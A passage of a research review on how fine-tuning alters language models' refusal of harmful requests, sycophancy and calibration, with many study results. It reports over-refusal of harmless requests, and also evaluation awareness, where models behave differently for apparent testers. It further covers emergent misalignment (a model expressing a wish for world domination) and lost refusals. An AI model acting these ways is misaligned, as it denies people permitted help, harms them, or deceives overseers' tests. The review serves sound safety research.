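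Qi and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B. The base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of plain harmful requests. When they started its replies with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. They also compared the base and chat models' token probabilities along harmful answers and found most of the difference in the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this shallowness as an established property of current models.

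The 2024 paper's token-by-token analysis of fine-tuning used harmful training data, so it supports the explanation for benign data only by analogy. Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two amounts of extra refusal training, then fine-tuned each version on 100 Alpaca examples. Starting the replies with an apology cut the harmfulness rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with more refusal training, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. The opening words therefore matter a great deal, but they don't fully explain the harmful replies.

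Instruction datasets consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so a model may learn to answer whatever it receives. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) found that training a model to answer harmless prompts it used to refuse can also make it more likely to answer harmful ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, this training raised the average harm score on one benchmark to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after training on an ordinary cleaned version of Alpaca.

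The second number limits how much the explanation can account for. Starting models refuse few ordinary prompts, so most benign datasets contain few examples that teach this kind of lesson. Such examples may matter more in fields such as medicine or security, where harmless questions often sound dangerous. The change would also be easy to miss, because the model's refusal rate on ordinary harmless instructions hardly moved (3.0% before and 3.5% after).

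**Overlap in parameters.** Training on a new task may alter the same weights that refusal depends on. Examples that push those weights in a direction that conflicts with safety do more damage, but removing them doesn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing 100 Alpaca examples with little conflict. In three versions of Llama, the harmfulness rate still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second way of choosing examples gave 62% to 71%.

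Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical reason why avoiding conflict at the start might not be enough. They measure lost safety as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal safe replies. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then

lost safety ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a small move in each direction changes the model's replies. The argument has three conditions:

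1. F is large in only a few directions, so safety is sensitive to movement in those directions and not in others.
2. Fine-tuning initially moves the weights almost at right angles to the sensitive directions.
3. As training continues, the path curves towards them.

Movement caused by a steady curve grows with the square of training time t, just as distance does under constant acceleration. The decline in safety depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the decline by 16, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

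The paper calls the damage "structurally inevitable" under these conditions, but the third condition is an assumption that Springer and colleagues say is currently impractical to measure. The step to t⁴ also has a gap. Total movement across all directions grows in proportion to t, so the error in the formula above can be as large as t³. Early in training, t³ is larger than t⁴, and the paper's two theorems alone don't rule out that the error cancels the effect.

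The experiments test other parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues confirmed that F is concentrated in a few directions. They also calculated an overlap score, which combines F with the weight changes from a finished fine-tune. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated harmful and bad-advice datasets from benign ones. With LoRA it didn't, and no experiment checked the t⁴ law. The harm scores themselves, again from 1 to 5, varied greatly between models:

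| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Explicitly harmful | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Llama's harmfulness score didn't rise after LoRA training on summaries or maths, although Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Training on the same maths problems, however, raised Qwen's score most of the way to the level it reached after training on harmful data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial damage from LoRA training on GSM8K in a larger Llama model, so a safe result for one model doesn't guarantee one even for a closely related model.

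Fine-tuning doesn't seem to erase a model's ability to recognise harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found that in the intermediate layers of a fine-tuned Llama, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but a stronger compliance signal overtook it. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take speech as input.

Guo and colleagues go further and place the cause in the last layers. They copied the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal had over compliance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only the conversion into token probabilities comes after the final layer. Copying that layer's output would restore most of the original behaviour wherever the damage had occurred.

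The repair experiment is better evidence that the knowledge survives. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on just ten safety examples reduced the harmfulness rate to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful, but they could have taught it to refuse too readily. The harmfulness rate can't rule this out, because an over-refusing model could also score 0%.

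## Which of the three behaviours move together

Two behaviours can correlate across a model's answers without changing together during fine-tuning. For example, if a chatbot gives more flattery and more unsafe help in response to emotional messages than to calm ones, the two will correlate across its answers. Yet training that removes the flattery might leave the unsafe help unchanged. Behaviours can also change together when there is no single answer on which to compare them. Tests of calibration and jailbreaks use different prompts, so they may have no answers in common, but one round of fine-tuning could still make both behaviours worse.

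A developer about to fine-tune a model needs to know whether two behaviours will change together. That requires measuring both on the same model before and after the same training. Few experiments do this, and a large set of correlations is not a substitute.

### Correlated answers in Gemini

For *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) collected 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models to 350 prompts. Some prompts demanded praise or agreement with a false statement, and others asked for help with something unethical. Each model was tested without a special system prompt and with each of two that told it to put truth ahead of agreement. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored every response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, untruthfulness and compliance, with higher scores worse. The correlation was 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness, 0.36 between sycophancy and compliance, and 0.32 between untruthfulness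 and compliance.

Keough takes this as a sign that failures cluster. But the judge gave all three scores in a single pass, so a bad impression on one scale could have affected the others, and Keough acknowledges that the data can't separate this from a real link. The system prompts may also account for some of the correlation. The simpler of the two cut average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16 and raised the share of responses that refused or challenged the user from 88% to almost 100%. Pooling responses with and without that prompt would produce a correlation even if there were none within either group.

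Untruthfulness is also not the same as poor calibration, and the audit did not record the models' confidence. The judge had no reference answers to check against. It gave 94% of responses the best possible score for truthfulness, so the correlations on that scale depend on the remaining 6%.

The correlation between sycophancy and compliance also depends on who scores the responses. On 73 responses scored by both the judge model and five people, it was 0.71 in the people's scores and 0.07 in the judge's. Neither figure is typical, because the raters included Keough and three relatives, and Keough had picked responses on which the judge's repeated votes disagreed. On a broader sample of 1,200 responses, three other judge models produced correlations between 0.23 and 0.41.

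Comparing generations of Gemini comes closer to testing whether the behaviours move together. With no special system prompt, average sycophancy rose from 1.90 in Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in Gemini 3.0. Pooled across all system prompts, the share of responses that refused or challenged the user fell between 2.0 and 2.5 by 10.1 points on demands for praise, but by only 2.6 points on unethical proposals. Google presumably changed a great deal between these releases, so the figures can't show what caused either change.

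### Sycophancy and direct refusal

A better test deliberately changes one behaviour and then measures the other. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) did this with three Qwen3.5 base models, of 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters, to find out whether a less sycophantic model also refuses more harmful requests.

The researchers first looked for an internal marker of sycophancy. Each model wrote both a sycophantic and an independent reply to the same 1,400 requests. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to find the feature that differed most between the two sets of replies. Adding this feature to the 2B model's activity as it wrote turned 88% of its independent replies sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 57% of its sycophantic replies independent.

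Next they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. In some runs they added the sycophancy feature throughout training and removed it afterwards. This made the finished model less sycophantic, because the model needs a certain amount of the feature to reproduce the training replies, and when the researchers supply part of it, the weights have less to learn.

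A simplified version of the argument treats the feature as a single number. Let a be the amount that the weights supply, a₀ the amount they supplied before training, a† the amount that fits the training replies best, and β the dose that the researchers add. Training then minimises

½w(a + β − a†)² + ½ρ(a − a₀)²

where w is the pressure to fit the replies and ρ is the resistance to moving away from the start. The minimum is at

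a = (w(a† − β) + ρa₀) / (w + ρ)

so a dose of β reduces what the weights learn by βw / (w + ρ). Once the researchers remove the dose, the model has less of the feature than it would have had after ordinary fine-tuning. A negative dose leaves it with more. This explains the direction of the effect but can't predict its size in a real network.

The method changed sycophancy much more than direct refusal. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 35B model gave sycophantic answers to 345 of 400 test prompts and directly refused 237 of 296 harmful requests. With a dose of 5, it gave 131 sycophantic answers, a fall of 53.5 percentage points, and 242 direct refusals, a rise of 1.7 points. In the 2B model, the same dose cut sycophancy by 43.0 points and direct refusal by 7.1. The 9B model, at a larger dose, also became much less sycophantic and refused slightly less. Negative doses raised sycophancy in all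 three models and had little effect on direct refusal.

Even the small gain in the 35B model may be unrelated to sycophancy. When the researchers repeated the training with random features from the same autoencoder, some raised direct refusal by as much or more. Evidently, disturbing a model during training can change how often it refuses, whatever the feature represents.

The two measurements also partly overlap. Harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of prompt the researchers used to find the sycophancy feature, and they made up 57 of the 400 prompts in the sycophancy test. This overlap would tend to create a link between sycophancy and refusal, so the lack of a consistent link is more convincing, and any link that does appear is less convincing.

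One result fits the general conclusion poorly. In the 2B model, a dose of 5 lowered direct refusal by 7 points from the 41.9% measured after ordinary fine-tuning, but doubling the dose to 10 raised it to 75.7%. The paper doesn't test for over-refusal, so the model may have become better at declining harmful requests or merely more reluctant to answer anything that sounds alarming.

### Refusal under social pressure

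Wang, Zou and Wu then sent the same 296 requests with a few sentences of pressure added at the end. In these sentences, the user praised the model, appealed to trust, claimed to depend on the model or expressed disappointment with other assistants, and always asked for a direct answer. The table shows the percentage of requests that each version refused.

| Model | Version | Direct request | With pressure |
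|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Base | 41.9 | 65.2 |
| 2B | Ordinary sycophancy training | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| 2B | With the feature, dose 10 | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| 9B | Base | 87.2 | 90.9 |
| 9B | Ordinary sycophancy training | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| 9B | With the feature, dose 80 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| 35B | Base | 88.9 | 91.9 |
| 35B | Ordinary sycophancy training | 80.4 | 64.2 |
| 35B | With the feature, dose 30 | 85.8 | 90.5 |

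Sycophancy training lowered the two larger models' refusal rates under pressure by more than 25 points, about three times the drop on direct requests. Adding the feature during training restored 95% of the refusals lost under pressure in the 35B model and 57% in the 9B model, and it raised the 2B model's rate above its original level. The 95% figure comes from a version of the 35B model trained with a larger dose of the feature than the version whose sycophancy fell by 62.0%.

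In the 35B model, the version with ordinary training and the version with the feature both refused the same 235 requests when the user asked plainly. Comparing the two on only these requests makes the result more persuasive. When the user applied pressure, the ordinary version gave harmful help on 54 of them where the other did not, and the reverse never happened, so a test of direct refusal alone would have missed this difference.

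The pressure test partly measures sycophancy, because the user's approval is at stake in it but not in a bare request. This makes the result less surprising. The experiment also shows that the effect can be large even when direct refusal has changed little.

All three base models refused more often under pressure, by 23 points in the smallest, perhaps because a plea not to refuse makes a request look more suspicious. Pressure lowered refusal only after sycophancy training, and only in the two larger models. Half of the training data was Alpaca, which can weaken refusal by itself, and without a run on Alpaca alone we can't tell how much of the loss came from the sycophantic replies. The researchers used a single random seed and describe their choice of positive doses as exploratory. They left the random features out of the pressure test, although these had matched the gains in direct refusal.

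Other experiments also show that sycophancy can rise without much loss of direct refusal. In the Oxford warmth study, covered in the next section, the warmer models refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the originals. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on sycophantic answers in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*. The models' scores on measures of misalignment, which included harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, rose by less than five points.

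The same training had a clearer effect on evaluation awareness, meaning how far a model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. Baek and colleagues first taught the models to associate tests with type hints, which are optional labels in Python code. They then gave the models programming tasks alongside text written in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user. After sycophancy training, the models' use of type hints distinguished the two styles better, with a statistically significant improvement in three of the four models. This may be because a model that has learned to match its answers to the user also becomes more sensitive to how the user writes. If a sycophantic model responds differently to people who sound like testers, its good result on an obvious safety test is less reassuring.

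### Training models never to refuse

Researchers can also remove refusal and check whether sycophancy changes. Developers sometimes train "helpful-only" models, which are meant to comply with every request, to find out what a dangerous person could do with a model. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines five of these models: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two altered Qwen models. Most of them validated users' delusions.

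One of the Qwen models was Jinx. Zhao and Dong (2025) presented the Jinx models as never refusing while keeping the original models' reasoning and instruction-following abilities. A developer who checked only those abilities would have had no warning about the delusions.

Too little is public about how these five models were trained to show what caused the sycophancy, so the researchers also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, mixing in some maths problems to preserve general ability. These models also became sycophantic and gave some misaligned answers to harmless questions. When the researchers replaced the harmful data with the same amount of harmless data, compliance with harmful requests stayed low and no egregious misalignment appeared, so the content of the data mattered as well as the fine-tuning itself.

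They then tried to repair the models with character training, which uses questions and answers about a written description of how a helpful-only model should behave. They also trained some versions on synthetic documents based on that description. Misalignment and the tendency to validate delusions had arisen together. The training reduced misalignment, but the models still often validated delusions, even though part of the training was meant to prevent it.

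Helpful-only training also made the models less warm. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a break-up and then asked about something else, the original models almost always expressed sympathy, while many of the helpful-only models only answered the question. So a model can become less warm while becoming more willing to endorse a user's false beliefs. A developer who checked only for effusive replies would miss this form of sycophancy.

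Together with the Qwen3.5 results, this suggests that the link may be stronger in one direction than the other. Training a model to comply with anything seems to make it more sycophantic, perhaps because both involve giving users what they want. But reducing sycophancy doesn't reliably restore direct refusal, which also depends on detecting that a request is harmful.

### One remedy for sycophancy and jailbreaks

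Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat sycophancy and jailbreaks as versions of the same mistake, in which a model responds well to a plain prompt but badly once the prompt includes something irrelevant, such as the user's preferred answer or a role-play. Their remedy, output consistency, is to train the model to give the altered prompt the same reply it gave to the plain one. A variant, activation consistency, trains the model's internal activity on the altered prompt to resemble its activity on the plain one.

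The table gives percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained one set of models against sycophancy and another against jailbreaks, so the models in the second column are different from those in the last two columns.

| Method | Avoids the user's wrong answer | Attack success rate, ClearHarm | Answers harmless requests, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.0 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
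| Output consistency | 89.2 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| Activation consistency | 86.7 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 3.5 | 63.8 |

Output consistency reduced sycophancy slightly. It also reduced jailbreaks, but the model refused many harmless requests. These requests looked harmful, so ordinary users would notice less over-refusal than the test results suggest. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would help, but they did not try this.

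The other rows suggest that a method's success against sycophancy is a poor guide to its success against jailbreaks. DPO made Gemini much harder to jailbreak in one run and considerably more sycophantic in the other. In Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, both forms of consistency training worked about equally well on sycophancy, with 74.0% and 73.3% of wrong suggestions avoided. On jailbreaks, output consistency cut the attack success rate from 88.8% to 33.7%, while activation consistency only cut it to 72.4%.

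The published results show only that one method can treat each behaviour separately. Trying to jailbreak a model trained only against sycophancy would show whether the behaviours move together, but the paper includes no such cross-test.

### Sycophancy and calibration

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* is the most direct experiment on sycophancy and calibration, and despite its title it found no statistically significant effect. Sahoo compared three versions of Qwen3-8B: the original model, one with neutral fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and one trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. Confident wording could add up to 0.5.

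All three models then answered 1,000 MMLU questions. Sahoo fitted a correction to each model's probabilities on 200 of the questions and applied it to the other 800. The last column shows ECE after this correction.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 0.060 |
| Neutral fine-tuning | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 0.037 |
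| Sycophancy training | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 0.042 |

The difference of 0.006 between the untouched and sycophantic models has a p-value of 0.38, so a gap at least that large would not be unusual if the training had no effect. Sahoo argues that some damage remained after the correction, because the sycophantic model still had a higher ECE than the neutral one. But the untouched model had the highest ECE of all after correction, so the same reasoning would imply that sycophancy training improved calibration.

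The result is also only weak evidence against a link. The main text gives no sycophancy rate after training, so the training may have had little effect on sycophancy. Qwen3-8B had corrected the planted error in two of the three sample prompts that Sahoo inspected beforehand. The reward for confident wording acted on the model's text, but the test used the probabilities of the option letters. The calibration studies showed that fine-tuning can change one without the other. Even a clear rise in ECE could have come from that reward rather than from sycophancy, because it encourages confidence whether or not the user has an opinion.

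A better-founded reason to expect a connection is that making a model less sycophantic can worsen its calibration. A firmer model resists more suggestions, but it is also more confident, and it becomes miscalibrated if its confidence outgrows its accuracy. Suppose a model gets 70% of two-option questions right and always favours its own answer by 0.85 in log-odds, which is a confidence of 70%. Its ECE is zero. If a user's wrong suggestion reduces that lead by 1.5, every correct answer flips. Now suppose post-training raises the lead to 3 and the effect of the suggestion to 2, while accuracy stays at 70%. No answers flip, but the model is now 95% confident and its ECE is 0.25. Someone who measured only the flip rate would see an improvement and miss the worse calibration.

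In this example the lead grew faster than the user's influence. If post-training had multiplied both by the same factor, the model would have become overconfident but its flip rate would not have changed. Temperature scaling divides both by the same factor, which lowers confidence without changing any answers, whether or not the prompt includes a suggestion. A developer can therefore fix this kind of miscalibration without changing the flip rate.

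Something similar seems to happen in real models. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B was among the models that became firmer with post-training. In a study by Proskurina and colleagues, it was among those whose token probabilities became much worse calibrated while accuracy stayed about the same. The findings come from separate experiments, so the connection between them is an inference, but they are still a good reason not to treat a lower flip rate as a sign of better calibration.

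### Refusal and calibration

A search found no studies that measured both calibration and refusal of harmful requests before and after the same fine-tuning. Neither of the two papers called *RefusalBench* is such a study, because each uses one of the key terms in a different sense.

*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology prompts, uses "calibration" to mean refusing the right requests. It measures this with Youden's J, the share of requests correctly refused minus the share wrongly refused. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the riskier prompts as often as Opus 4.6 did, but it also refused 23 harmless research prompts that 4.6 had answered, and Youden's J fell by about 65%. This drop clearly reflects over-refusal and is unrelated to the model's confidence.

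*RefusalBench* (2025) measures confidence, but it uses "refusal" to mean declining to answer because the text supplied with a question doesn't support an answer. Models were badly calibrated both when they declined (ECEs of 0.23 to 0.52) and when they answered (0.41 to 0.58). These figures don't help much here, because knowing when a document lacks an answer is a different skill from knowing when a request is dangerous.

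Refusal can also affect a calibration score without any change in confidence. For example, a model might answer 100 science questions at 80% confidence and get 80 right, for an ECE of zero. After fine-tuning, it declines 20 of them because they mention dangerous chemicals, and it used to get all 20 right. Its confidence on the remaining 80 is still 80%, but it gets only 60 of them right, or 75%, so its ECE rises to 0.05. A researcher who ignored the refusals would mistake a rise in over-refusal for a decline in calibration.

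### When narrow data has broad effects

Some training data changes many behaviours at once. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes how fine-tuning on bad advice about one narrow topic makes a model malicious on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, with the insecure-code experiment described at the start of this report, and published a version of that work in *Nature* in January 2026.

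Betley and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code models refused more harmful requests but gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so their misalignment is not simply a loss of refusal.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines the same distinction using a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training and answered harmful queries. It scored only 7% for misalignment, all from a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as safety-trained models fine-tuned the same way. So in GPT-4o, willingness to answer harmful queries did not entail broad misalignment, and safety training did not prevent fine-tuning from causing it.

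The behaviours don't separate neatly in Jinx, which was often egregiously misaligned, even recommending crimes and expressing a wish for world domination. The helpful-only study also found that the amount of misalignment depended on where the compliance examples came from. Removing refusal can therefore have broad or narrow effects, and a developer can't tell which from the model's compliance alone.

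The effects may be broad because many behaviours share an internal cause. OpenAI's researchers found several features associated with misaligned personas that became more active after training on bad advice, and experiments linked these features causally to the bad behaviour. If fine-tuning strengthens such a feature, every behaviour that depends on it may change.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) extended this approach to sycophancy. It identified internal directions for malice, sycophancy and making things up, and found that training on narrow datasets containing errors could strengthen more than one of these traits. Wang, Zou and Wu adapted their method from this paper. A model that makes up an answer and gives it 10% confidence may still be perfectly calibrated, so making things up is different from poor calibration.

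Most of these broad shifts followed training on data that was wrong, malicious or indiscriminately compliant. They are a reason to test several behaviours after any fine-tuning, but they don't show that ordinary business data will change all three together.

The table sets out the evidence on joint movement. It omits the Gemini audit, whose correlations are between scores for the same answers.

| Behaviours | Evidence | Result | Strength |
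|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and direct refusal | Wang, Zou and Wu; Baek and colleagues | Mostly separate, with one large exception in a small model | Moderate |
| Sycophancy and refusal under social pressure | Wang, Zou and Wu | Refusal fell as sycophancy rose, and largely recovered when it fell | Suggestive: three models, one seed, no random-feature control |
| Compliance training and sycophancy | *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* | Training to comply also produced sycophancy | Suggestive |
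| Sycophancy and other jailbreaks | Irpan and colleagues | One method can reduce both in separate runs | No direct test of joint movement |
| Sycophancy and calibration | *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* | No significant change in ECE | Weak: the sycophancy training may not have worked |
| Flip rate and overconfidence | Yao and colleagues; Proskurina and colleagues | Flips can fall while overconfidence grows | Sound in principle, but inferred from separate studies |
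| Refusal and calibration | None found | Unknown | None |
| Malice, sycophancy and making things up | *Persona Vectors* | Flawed narrow data can raise several traits | Good evidence that it happens, little on ordinary data |

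## When benchmark scores stay level and behaviour shifts

Researchers at Oxford trained five chatbots to be friendlier and found that the chatbots made more mistakes, although their scores on two standard benchmarks mostly stayed the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. After two passes through the data, the models' replies seemed warmer to human raters and scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth.

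Each model answered 1,625 questions before and after this training. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA, MedQA (medicine) and a smaller set about conspiracy theories and disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were right. The researchers also repeated the questions with added sentences in which the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the chatbot, mentioned what was at stake or claimed to believe a wrong answer.

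| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| An emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Only about 4 points of the 11-point figure reflect increased sycophancy, meaning a stronger influence from the user's opinion. The rest reflects a more general loss of accuracy, since the models made about 7 points more errors even when the user expressed no belief.

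The paper's abstract gives a much larger range, 10 to 30 points. None of the averages in the table exceeds 12.1, so this range must refer to the larger gaps found for particular combinations of model, question set and message. A developer planning something similar should expect a result nearer the averages, though some combinations were far worse.

### Level on which benchmark?

The five warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. But error rates rose by 4.9 points on TriviaQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA and 8.6 on MedQA, which are also accuracy benchmarks. A developer who checked only TriviaQA would have had some warning.

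Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since MMLU also covers medicine and general facts. The format may matter more. MMLU is multiple choice, while the researchers rewrote MedQA's exam questions as messages from a worried relative ("My brother, a 15-year-old…"), so even the plain medical questions had some social context. But multiple choice can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K answers are free text and those scores also stayed level. The two groups of tests also differed in scoring and in how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers.

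The warm models refused the harmful requests in AdvBench about as often as the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues call AdvBench an adversarial-attacks benchmark, but here it tested whether the models refused direct requests, not whether they resisted varied jailbreaks. The training data may have kept refusal rates from falling. The researchers deliberately made refusals by ChatGPT one of six equally common conversation types, so the models saw many examples of warm refusals. A company that trained a companion chatbot only on friendly, helpful chats might get a different result. The experiment didn't measure confidence, so it gives no evidence about calibration.

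### The cold control

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the data. To control for this, the researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. If fine-tuning itself had caused the errors, the cold models should have become worse too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

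The control is cleanest for Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, whose warm and cold versions were trained with identical settings. GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for its cold version because training was unstable. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) used the control on only two models, and GPT-4o's cold version was added later. Llama-8b and Mistral-Small had no cold version.

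Two other checks support the conclusion. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without training, also increased errors, though less consistently. The largest increases were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when the user stated a false belief.

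It is less clear which part of warmth causes the harm. The researchers' definition combined empathy, informal language and inclusive pronouns with validating language, and validation is already close to sycophancy. Training on replies that were kind but didn't validate the user might have had a smaller effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, might help, but they haven't tested this. Even so, the study is much stronger evidence than the GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI changed several things at once.

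### Medical, legal and financial models

Many developers fine-tune a model for a subject without wanting to change its personality. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, fine-tunes made under controlled conditions, and the models they started from. Safety scores often changed a great deal, and models frequently improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others.

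Safety tests can give conflicting results after fine-tuning, which makes it hard to say that it made a model "less safe" without naming a test. These conflicts also undermine the common practice of testing only the starting model. But they don't by themselves show that an accuracy score would have missed the change.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared the accuracy and resistance to contradiction of Qwen3-8B and a version fine-tuned on medical text. Both models judged 40 cases in a clean form and again with a contradiction added. In one case, a patient denied drinking although the blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver disease. The fine-tuned model reversed 14 of its 28 correct judgements. The starting model reversed 9, and its published rate of 27% implies that it had made 33 correct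 judgements.

The fine-tuned model got 28 clean cases right and the starting model got 33, which suggests that the clean cases did give some warning, contrary to what Shen and colleagues conclude. On a separate set of 40 cases about urgency, the fine-tuned model got 34 right in clean form, whereas five of the seven models in the study got 39. Accuracy was therefore not equal, although these gaps are small enough to be chance.

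The difference in reversals could be chance too. If we treat the two groups of cases as independent, a gap as large as 14 in 28 against 9 in 33 would turn up about one time in ten even if the models were equally stable. The paper's p-value of 0.0005 comes from a different test, of whether contradictions changed the fine-tuned model's judgements at all. But most of the other measures moved in the same direction. The fine-tuned model changed its judgement with the patient's age, sex or place of residence in 13 of 40 pairs of cases, compared with 6 for the starting model. So this fine-tune probably did some harm, but we can't infer from one pair of models what medical training usually does.

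There was no clear trend in a larger sample of medical models. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. They compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts. The average difference favoured the medical models by 3.4 points but was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

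An average near zero can hide large changes in individual models. The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma did worse than its counterpart, and the 27-billion version did better. These are finished products whose makers used different data and methods, so the comparison can't show why UltraMedical did better.

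Nakao and Takemoto also tested a simple fix, reminding the model in the prompt to behave responsibly. This raised the smaller MedGemma's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%.

### Small models and a misleading apostrophe

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) gives a more controlled comparison across subjects. Three small models were fine-tuned on healthcare, legal and financial data with the same training recipe, using three random seeds each. The table shows the two models that already had some safety training. The third, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 harmful requests even before fine-tuning. The requests were plain, so the last column measures failures to refuse direct requests.

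| Model | Training data | Change in TruthfulQA (points) | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Healthcare | −6.9 | 1.5% → 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Legal | −0.8 | 1.5% → 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Finance | −5.6 | 1.5% → 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Healthcare | −2.6 | 8.5% → 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Legal | +2.2 | 8.5% → 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | +2.1 | 8.5% → 11.2% |

For Gemma, TruthfulQA was a reasonable warning sign, since the score fell most when refusals fell most. It was not for Llama, whose score rose after financial training even though the model failed to refuse about five more requests out of 200. That increase is small and, with three seeds, may be noise. Paramkusham calls TruthfulQA a measure of "factual calibration", but the test ignores the model's confidence, so these results don't show whether calibration changed.

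The first version of the paper reported that Llama failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training, but the correct figure was about 10%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the fine-tuned model often used a curly one, which accounted for most of the apparent drop in refusals. Fine-tuning changes style as well as substance, so a scoring method that worked on the original model may not work on the fine-tuned one.

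### The same data in nine languages

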